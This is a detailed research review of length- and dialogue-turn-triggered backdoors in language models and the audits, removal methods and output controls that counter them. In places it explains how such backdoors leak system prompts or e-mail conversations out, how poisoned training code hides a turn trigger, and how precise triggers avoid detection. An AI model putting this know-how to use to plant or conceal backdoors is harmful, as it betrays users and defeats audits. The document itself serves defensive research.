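Length triggers are easier to detect when they also fire on inputs just outside the intended length. If an exact-length backdoor also fires half the time on inputs one token too short or too long, the chance that 1,000 random prompts activate it rises from 11.5% to about 21.7%. A test can also reveal a threshold trigger with inputs slightly below the threshold. Wen and colleagues' prompt-leaking model had a threshold of 64 tokens but leaked in 15% of trials at 60 tokens, so twenty independent trials at that length would produce at least one leak 96% of the time. An attacker can reduce the chance of detection by making the trigger more precise.

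A single test can miss a backdoor whose payload appears only some of the time. Wen and colleagues' e-mail payload appeared in 78% of conversations above 700 tokens, so one test above that length would miss it about one time in five. Three independent tests would all miss it about one time in a hundred.

A length sweep can miss a backdoor that also requires a particular word. The hybrid backdoor that requires "cf" at the start of a long enough input would stay inactive at every length if no test began with "cf". For a threshold trigger, the auditor could try each token at the start of one very long input, which would take one test for each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. Trying each token at each of 8,192 lengths would take about 400 million tests. If the word could appear anywhere, the auditor could put thousands of different tokens in the padding and test them together. Nobody appears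 to have tried this, and it would probably still miss a phrase of several tokens.

### Clean models also change with length

A difference between short and long inputs does not by itself show that a model has a backdoor. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that the performance of 18 models varied significantly with input length, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a database for AI applications, but academic studies report similar results.

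In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail on long inputs because they lose track of the question. They extended 1,000 exam questions to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant text. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of them word for word, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. In another example, a model given a trivial sum with 25,000 blank spaces in the middle replied that it lacked the information to solve it.

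Safety behaviour also changes, and this could look even more like a backdoor. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens, while the rate for xAI's Grok 4 Fast fell from about 80%. Hadeliya and colleagues report a fall to about 10% in their abstract but a fall by half in their results section. An attacker might want a model that refuses harmful requests in a short test but accepts more of them in long use. Nothing suggests that anyone planted this behaviour in Grok.

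Some changes that occur without a backdoor are also fairly sudden. Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, gave Qwen2.5-7B reading tests of many lengths and scored how closely its answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.556 when the input filled 40% of the model's 128,000-token window to 0.302 at 50%, and stayed low beyond that. Taking short and long texts from different datasets, as they did, usually makes such comparisons unreliable, but this drop falls entirely within the long-text dataset's range, so the change of dataset does not explain it. However, the longer texts were still different stories from the shorter ones, and the result comes from one model.

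Most of these measurements are from 2025, and newer models may be steadier, so an auditor would have to measure the natural changes in the model under test.

### Telling a switch from a decline

Length triggers can be much steeper than a natural decline. *Instruction Capacity* gives a useful comparison. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) measured how often models lose the text they are working on in a word-replacement task. The odds of this failure, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow roughly with the text's length to the power of 3.5:

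$$
\frac{p}{1-p}\propto L^{3.5}
$$

Doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 11, a steep but gradual increase. If a failure rate of 15% at 60 tokens followed this rule, it would be about 21% at 67 tokens. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the leak rate rose from 15% to 100% over the same seven tokens.

A length trigger may be harder to distinguish from a natural drop at greater lengths. Qwen's natural drop took place over about 12,800 tokens, a 25% increase in length, while the transition in the leak experiment took a 12% increase. If a length trigger's transition widens in proportion to its threshold, a backdoor set at 58,000 tokens would take almost 7,000 tokens to switch on. That is not far from the width of Qwen's drop, which may be less than 12,800 tokens because the two scores were measured at widely spaced lengths. Nobody has measured a length trigger at such lengths.

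Replies can also help distinguish a backdoor from natural decline. Natural decline produces varied mistakes, while a backdoored classifier gives the same label each time and a model backdoored to leak information begins each reply in the same format. This difference does not help detect a payload that only shortens answers. The auditor can also test the model on different tasks. Natural decline varies between tasks, but a general-purpose length backdoor should switch on at about the same token count in all of them.

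If the model returns to normal behaviour at greater lengths, that would suggest the trigger is a band of lengths. Methods designed to find natural declines can discard this evidence. For example, the procedure that located Qwen's drop smooths the scores and ignores a fall that soon reverses. However, a reversal does not prove that a model has a backdoor, since GPT-4.1-nano refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000.

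Comparison with a trusted base model, usually the open model from which someone made the suspect one, can remove much of the natural change. Let *s(L)* be how often the suspect model shows some behaviour at length *L*, *b(L)* the same rate for the base model, and *L*<sub>0</sub> a short reference length. The auditor computes

$$
D(L)=\big[s(L)-s(L_0)\big]-\big[b(L)-b(L_0)\big]
$$

Suppose refusals rise from 5% to 40% in the suspect model. If they rise from 6% to 39% in the base model, *D* is 2 points. If they rise from 6% to 8% in the base model, *D* is 33 points, and the auditor should test the lengths in between.

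The comparison might raise a false alarm, because fine-tuning on short examples might change how a model handles long inputs even without a backdoor. A better control is a copy of the base model that the auditor has fine-tuned for the same task on trusted data. The comparison would also miss a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both models would change together and *D* would stay near zero.

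A sweep over many lengths also produces false alarms by chance. If a clean model gives an odd reply to 1% of inputs, a sweep of 390 lengths will flag about four lengths, and a sweep of 8,192 will flag about 82. The auditor should repeat each flagged length with new requests and new padding, because a length trigger will fire again and most chance failures will not recur.

### Tests that need the model's weights

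An auditor with the model's files can change the position indices directly. Wen and colleagues made a 90-token backdoor fire on stories of 30 to 60 tokens by stretching these indices. To test for such a backdoor, the auditor would run the same short requests with the indices multiplied by larger and larger factors, and look for one output that comes to dominate the responses. This requires no padding or changes to the words.

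However, the multipliers soon become extreme. To give a 60-token request the same first-to-last distance as a 5,000-token input, the auditor would have to multiply its position indices by about 85. Neighbouring tokens would then be 85 positions apart, and a clean model would probably fail to process them correctly.

Leaving a single gap in the indices preserves the spacing between most words, but clean models can fail that test too. Du and colleagues placed masked tokens between the information needed for a task and the question about it. The model could attend only to the original words, so only the distance between the two parts changed. The table gives a clean Llama-3 model's accuracy and how many points it lost.

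| Task | Accuracy with no gap | Loss with 3,750 masked tokens | Loss with 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0% | 11.0 | 50.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 1.7 | 19.6 |
| Exam questions | 62.8% | 11.3 | 21.1 |
| Writing code | 57.3% | 5.5 | 50.0 |

An auditor who treated any loss of accuracy as a warning would therefore reject clean models. The useful sign of a backdoor is that the model gives the same unexpected output to many requests, at multipliers or gaps where a clean model still gives varied answers. A model that passes this test could still have a backdoor triggered by the number of visible tokens or by the dialogue turn, because stretching changes neither.

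The other white-box test trains a probe to read input length from the late layers. Wen and colleagues report last-layer AUCs of 1.0 for the backdoored model and 0.90 for the clean one, which are close enough to make a cut-off hard to set. They tested only one model of each kind, so their results don't show how much clean models vary. A clean model might keep a strong length signal for benign reasons, for example because it has to write longer summaries for longer documents. The result could also depend on which lengths the auditor compares. Wen and colleagues chose lengths on either side of a threshold they already knew.

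Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a clean model to imitate the suspect model's hidden states. Their method could provide a third test if the auditor grouped prompts by length instead of topic. In eight models with text-level triggers, the difference that remained between the clean and suspect models on triggered prompts was 7 to 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. It is unknown whether a length trigger would stand out as clearly.

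None of these methods is ready to certify a model as safe. Wen and colleagues used stretching and probing to study a backdoor they had planted themselves. To validate either method as an audit, researchers would have to test it on many clean and backdoored models without knowing which were which, and count the misses and false alarms.

### Testing deep conversations

Varying the length of a single message tests only the first turn, so it cannot reveal a backdoor that activates at the ninth. Conversations that end before the ninth turn also miss it, no matter how many subjects they cover. Lu and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit this gap because testing long conversations takes a lot of resources.

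The cost grows quickly because the model reads the whole conversation before each reply. With a system prompt of 100 tokens, user messages of 25 and replies of 75, the input at turn *t* has 25 + 100*t* tokens. A test of *T* turns makes the model read

$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T}(25+100t)=50T^2+75T
$$

tokens in total. For a fixed budget, greater depth means fewer conversations:

| Turns in each conversation | Tokens read in each | Conversations per million tokens |
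|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 1,625 | 615 |
| 9 | 4,725 | 211 |
| 15 | 12,375 | 80 |
| 50 | 128,750 | 7 |

Software that stores earlier computations reduces this cost, but the model still has to write every reply, and someone has to check them.

If an auditor can submit the whole conversation history, a more effective shortcut is to write the earlier messages in advance, including the model's replies, and ask for a reply only at the fiftieth turn. That input has 5,025 tokens, which allows 199 different conversations per million tokens instead of seven. If the backdoor stays active after its first target turn, one test at a late turn can reveal it. If it fires at only one turn, the auditor has to test each turn separately, but 50 turns are far fewer than 8,192 lengths.

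This weakens Lu and colleagues' argument about the effort testing takes, but only for auditors with that kind of access. The prepared replies may differ from what the model would have written, but Lu and colleagues' backdoors still fired on 91.73% of target turns in conversations from unfamiliar datasets. An auditor who has only a public chat window still has to hold the conversation turn by turn.

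Shallow tests may also catch a turn trigger by accident. On the unfamiliar collections, the average Clean Rate was 98.95%, so the payload appeared in about 1% of the turns that should have been clean. If these errors were spread evenly over the first eight turns, about 8% of eight-turn conversations would contain one. For conversations like those in training, the figure would be about 0.3%. But the errors may cluster at the eighth turn, and a test that stopped at the fifth would then miss them.

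To detect a payload that shortens answers, testers need to compare the model with a clean one at each turn. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 rated the replies of clean and backdoored models out of ten. The backdoored models scored within about 0.4 points of the clean ones before the ninth turn, and 1.9 to 3.3 points lower from the ninth turn on.

When a model's behaviour changes late in a conversation, the trigger could be the turn number or the length. To tell which, an auditor can divide the same text into eight or nine messages, and compare a long conversation at the eighth turn with a short one at the ninth. Lu and colleagues' DeepSeek backdoor fired on the short ninth-turn inputs but almost never on the long eighth-turn ones, the opposite of what a length trigger would do.

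## Removing the backdoor and limiting the damage

The surest way to repair a model whose behavior changes at a certain length or dialogue turn is to return to a copy from before the poisoning and retrain it without the poisoned data. To do this, the owner must have such a copy and know how the poisoned data got in. Otherwise, the owner has to change the backdoored weights, change the model's input, or restrict what its output can do.

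### Sorting the training data by length

Wen and colleagues write that their attack needs so few examples that statistical checks of the training data are largely ineffective. They did not test this claim, and it seems too pessimistic if the owner sorts the data by length. Suppose 3,000 clean news stories are spread evenly over four topics, and 300 of them have at least 90 tokens. About 75 of these long stories are about world news. If an attacker adds 90 long stories labelled World, the share of World among long stories rises from 25% to 42%, or by nearly eight standard errors.

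Poison for an exact-length trigger should be even easier to spot. If the clean stories are spread evenly over 100 lengths, each length has about 30 of them. The attacker's chosen length would have 120 stories in total, and about four in five of those would be labeled World.

A cluster like this suggests poisoning but doesn't prove it, because long stories may really be about world affairs more often. The owner also has to check whether the labels are right. To avoid reading every story, the owner could train a classifier on only the short stories, which contain no poison if the trigger is a minimum length, and then look for long stories where the classifier's prediction differs from the label.

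In chat data, the owner can look directly for the payload. In the prompt-leak attack, every poisoned reply repeats the system prompt after the same opening words. In the e-mail attack, the poisoned replies call a tool the user never asked for. If a data provider has planted a turn trigger that shortens answers, the average reply length should drop at one particular turn.

Deleting only some of the poisoned examples may not be enough. Since 90 examples gave a success rate of about 91%, an owner who finds and deletes 200 out of 300 could still train a model with a working backdoor. Deleting the suspicious examples and retraining from a trusted model is better than adding benign examples at the suspicious lengths. The threshold trigger still had a 94.90% success rate after 100 benign examples were added.

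### Checking the code that computes the loss

These checks would find nothing in the turn attack because it leaves the stored conversations clean. Adding long, clean conversations could help the attacker, because the altered training code would also replace the later replies in those conversations and give the model more examples of the payload.

The owner therefore also has to check the code. Lu and colleagues did not test whether a code review would catch their attack, but the altered routine needs the turn number, a substitute reply and a rule for when to use it, none of which an ordinary routine needs. If the payload is a one-sentence version of each answer, the code must also generate the short versions or fetch them from somewhere. Even a reviewer who knows nothing about the backdoor can notice that the loss depends on the turn and ask why.

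Malicious code can be hard to spot in a large software package, so the owner should also test what the package does. One test is to run a single training step twice with the same starting weights and conversations, once using the suspect routine and once using a trusted one. The resulting weights should match except for rounding. Comparing the reported losses would be less reliable, because the routine could log the normal loss and train on a different one.

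This test should catch the attack that Lu and colleagues built even on two-turn conversations, because the attack's extra terms affect training at every turn. It would miss a simpler version that only swapped the later replies, unless the test included conversations long enough to reach the target turn. Code could also behave normally for the first thousand steps, so this test cannot replace reading the code.

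Once the owner has found the altered routine, they can fix the problem simply by fine-tuning the original model again on the same conversations, using a trusted routine.

### Further fine-tuning, pruning and quantization

People who download a finished model usually cannot retrain it from a clean starting point. Many will fine-tune it for their own purposes and might hope that this removes any backdoor. Wen and colleagues tested this on a model they had trained to leak its system prompt. After they fine-tuned it to sort news stories, it still leaked the prompt in about 40% of trials when the input was long enough. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model with the same training, so the owner could not have noticed the backdoor from the model's accuracy.

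A success rate of 40% may be enough for an attacker who can try again. If attempts are independent, five would produce at least one leak 92% of the time. The rate might have fallen further if the new training data had included many normal answers at the trigger lengths, but Wen and colleagues tried only this one task.

Lu and colleagues tried three changes to the weights of their turn-triggered models:

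| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning | Quantization | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.04% | 96.28% | 97.89% | 52.37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.64% | 95.32% | 89.21% | Not supported |
| Mistral-7B | 98.29% | 70.64% | 98.57% | Not supported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 99.43% | 97.00% | 87.21% | Not supported |

Fine-tuning made a large difference only in Mistral, and even there the backdoor worked on most target turns. Pruning had the largest effect, but it reduced Llama's score on MMLU's exam questions from 0.461 to 0.350. Guessing gives about 0.25 on these four-option questions, so Llama lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

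The turn-triggered backdoors may be unusually durable because the altered loss includes a term meant to help them survive such changes. The length backdoor had no such protection, so we can't conclude from the 40% that length triggers are easier to remove than turn triggers.

Text-level backdoors can survive the same treatments. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested three in Llama-3.1-8B that made the model answer harmful requests. One was triggered by a random string, one by a Shakespearean style and one by a sentence pattern. The attacks still succeeded 69% to 88% of the time after quantization, 71% to 92% after pruning, and 24% to 88% after fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests.

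### Planting a second backdoor and removing both

A backdoored model has to detect the trigger and then switch to the payload. It presumably detects a length differently from a word, but two backdoors with the same payload might use the same parts of the model to make the switch. Damaging those parts could then disable a backdoor even if the defender doesn't know its trigger.

Iwahana and colleagues found evidence of such sharing among text-level triggers that all had the same payload. For each trigger, they subtracted a model's activations (its internal values) on an ordinary prompt from those on the same prompt with the trigger, then averaged the difference over 50 prompts. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity of these averages was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for different types.

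In one defence, the defender adds a dummy backdoor with a trigger word of their choice, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain this word. In Llama, this reduced the success rates of three backdoors unknown to the defender from 78–93% to 1–7%. Training on ordinary refusals without the dummy trigger worked much less well. The method also worked on a trigger split into two strings in different parts of the prompt.

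However, the defender has to know what the unknown backdoor does. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests.

Nobody appears to have tried this on a length or turn trigger. A model owner worried about leaked system prompts could plant a leak triggered by a word and then train it away. This would help only if the attacker's length trigger used the same later steps in the model's computation. That is hard to check with the subtraction above, because a longer prompt also has different text.

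The defender's dummy backdoor could also have a length trigger. To remove it, the defender would train the model to answer normally on long inputs. This training might weaken the attacker's backdoor even if the two backdoors shared no internal mechanism, because the new examples would directly contradict the attacker's rule.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, also plant known backdoors in a compromised model. They report that the known and unknown backdoors then cluster together in the model's internal representations, and that further fine-tuning removes both. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the original. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but that doesn't show that the method works on every kind of trigger. The method dates from 2025, before either the length or the turn attack was published.

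### Whether removing one backdoor removes others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied models with eight backdoors that had different payloads. Some switched the output to French or German, while others changed its sentiment or capitalisation. Two made the model print a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then made the model unlearn one backdoor at a time by training it on texts that contained that backdoor's trigger but continued as the original text did.

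In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor also disabled the French one, as did unlearning either capitalisation backdoor. Training on ordinary text without any trigger did not disable the French backdoor. The transfer between two backdoors was strongest when unlearning each one changed the model's activations by similar amounts in the same components.

The results are less promising for a turn trigger like the one Lu and colleagues built. Its main payload was a fixed sentence, and fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when Bouger and colleagues unlearned the others. All eight triggers that Bouger and colleagues tested were strings of three unusual words. They warn that the models may only have learned to ignore such strings, and that unlearning may not transfer in the same way to triggers with another form, length or position. Learning to ignore unusual words would not disable a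 length trigger, because it doesn't use any.

### Suppressing shared features and pruning neurons

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for mechanisms that different backdoors share. These auxiliary networks represent a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers ran a clean and a backdoored model on the same triggered prompts and recorded which features differed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that differed most for at least two of three backdoors.

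Suppressing these features weakened other backdoors too. Suppressing one of them made a backdoor that misclassified sentiment 96% less successful, and a backdoor that gave harmful advice when the prompt named a certain country 79% less successful. The effect was weaker on a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly.

Mahmoud and colleagues also suppressed the features during fine-tuning, so that the model could not easily use them to learn a backdoor. Because this acts while the backdoor forms, it is a precaution for an owner who trains on untrusted data. The table shows the success rates with and without suppression.

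| Model and payload | Ordinary fine-tuning | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answering harmful requests | 95.00% | 3.03% |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful advice for one country | 89.00% | 2.02% |
| Qwen3-8B, wrong sentiment label | 100.00% | 8.57% |
| Gemma-3-4B, harmful advice for one country | 32.32% | 29.20% |

The triggers were words, phrases, passwords and facts stated in the prompt, and Mahmoud and colleagues list multi-turn conversations among the conditions that still need testing. The method could be tried on a length trigger with little adaptation. Both models read the same input, so a long news story can replace a prompt with a trigger phrase. Suitable autoencoders already exist for Gemma-3-4B, the model in which Wen and colleagues studied their backdoor most closely. The sentiment result is mildly encouraging because a wrong sentiment label is much like a wrong news label,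 but the last row shows that success in one model may not carry over to another.

Li and colleagues' neuron-pruning method depends more directly on a text trigger. It searches for a three-token string that makes the model treat a harmful request like a harmless one. It then compares each neuron's average activation with and without the string, and weakens the neurons that react most strongly. Li and colleagues report that changing 0.1% of the neurons reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms across six models, while the models kept 97% of their normal performance on average.

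Like Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, this search adds too few tokens to set off most length triggers and cannot set off a turn trigger. It might still return a string that gets past the model's refusals for another reason, and the method would then weaken neurons unrelated to the backdoor. If an audit had already found the trigger length, the defender could skip the search and compare neurons on long and short inputs. But some neurons may respond to length for legitimate reasons, and weakening them could make the model worse at handling long documents.

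### Changing the chat template

The owner can also change the format of the conversation given to the model instead of changing the weights. Lu and colleagues first replaced each model's own role names with "User:" and "Response:" and kept the rest of the template. The turn trigger still succeeded 86.18% of the time in Llama and at least 97.98% of the time in the other three models, so the backdoors do not depend on one particular role name.

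A more thorough change worked much better. Lu and colleagues rewrote 60% of the test conversations in an unfamiliar format, with different role tags, separators and message boundaries, but kept the text and its order. The attack's success rate over all conversations fell to between 39% and 46%, and most of the remaining successes came from the 40% still in the original format. On the rewritten conversations, the rate averaged 4.6%. When they rewrote every conversation, it stayed below 5%.

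Full rewriting reduced MMLU accuracy by 45.9% in the backdoored models. The four models averaged about 0.59, so that loss would bring them to roughly 0.32, not far above guessing. Clean models lost 47.4%, which suggests that the unfamiliar format, not the backdoor, causes the damage. An owner might recover the lost accuracy by fine-tuning the model on normal conversations in the new format, but would then have to check that the backdoor had not returned.

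A new template would do little against a length trigger. It might add or remove a few tokens per message, which would slightly change when a conversation reaches the threshold.

The owner could also limit how much of a conversation the model receives. If the software passes on only the last eight user messages and the replies between them, the model never receives a ninth turn. A cap on total tokens would similarly keep the input from reaching a length threshold above the cap. The owner could set both limits to the range that an audit has covered, so that users cannot exceed it. Neither team tested this, and the model would lose access to the start of every long conversation. The limits would also not stop a trigger that the audit missed within that range.

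### Changing the position indices

Stretching the position indices set off the backdoor in Gemma, so compressing them might keep it inactive. This is an untested idea, and simple arithmetic suggests that it would be impractical. Against a 90-token threshold, the software would have to keep the first and last tokens of a 5,000-token input less than 89 positions apart, which means multiplying every index by about

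$$
\frac{89}{4999}\approx 0.018
$$

Neighbouring tokens would then be less than a fiftieth of a position apart, and the model would probably lose track of word order.

The software could instead vary the spacing at random from one request to the next. An accomplice could no longer rely on one exact length, but wider spacing might set off a threshold trigger on short inputs. Changing the distances also makes clean models less accurate, so the owner would first have to measure the loss. Neither method would stop a backdoor that responds to visible tokens or turns.

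### Controlling tools and checking replies

If a backdoor remains in a model, ordinary software around the model can still block some payloads. This protection does not depend on the trigger, because the software checks the model's attempted actions.

When the model writes a tool call, the software can hold it until the user approves it. In the e-mail attack, a user who had been asking about recipes would see a request to send the whole conversation to a stranger. The request has to show the recipient and the full text, because a notice saying only that the assistant wants to send an e-mail could look harmless. People who approve many requests a day may stop reading them.

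A list of permitted recipients works even when the user isn't paying attention. The software refuses to send anything to an address outside the list, even if the model writes a valid call. The restriction has to cover every tool that can send data out, because a web request can leak a conversation as easily as an e-mail can. The list offers no protection if the attacker can read messages sent to a permitted address.

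A log of blocked calls could also help the owner discover the backdoor before many conversations reach the threshold. Wen and colleagues' model tried to send the e-mail in 1 of 100 conversations below 500 tokens. At that rate, the log for 10,000 short conversations would contain about 100 attempts to reach the same unknown address.

The software can catch a leaked system prompt by comparing each reply with the prompt before the user sees it and blocking any reply that repeats, say, 20 consecutive tokens. The payload in Wen and colleagues' attack copied the prompt word for word, so this check should catch it if the prompt has at least 20 tokens. The check would also block legitimate quotations, such as a shop's chatbot reciting the returns policy from its instructions. The owner can exempt such passages and keep passwords and other secrets out of the prompt.

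| Payload | Control outside the model | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail containing the conversation | User confirmation and a list of permitted recipients | A careless approval, if there is no list, or a message to a permitted address |
| System prompt in a reply | Comparison with the prompt | A translated or reworded version |
| Fixed message or advertisement | A filter for the known text | Every copy sent before someone reports it, and any new wording |
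| Wrong news label | Comparison with a second classifier | Errors in stories that the owner does not recheck |
| Shorter answer | Comparison with a second model | Most answers, unless the owner checks a sample at each turn |

The last two payloads are the hardest to block because each output looks acceptable by itself. The owner can send a sample of inputs to an independently trained model and compare the two models' outputs by length and turn. The comparison may reveal a pattern, but most users will already have received the worse answers.
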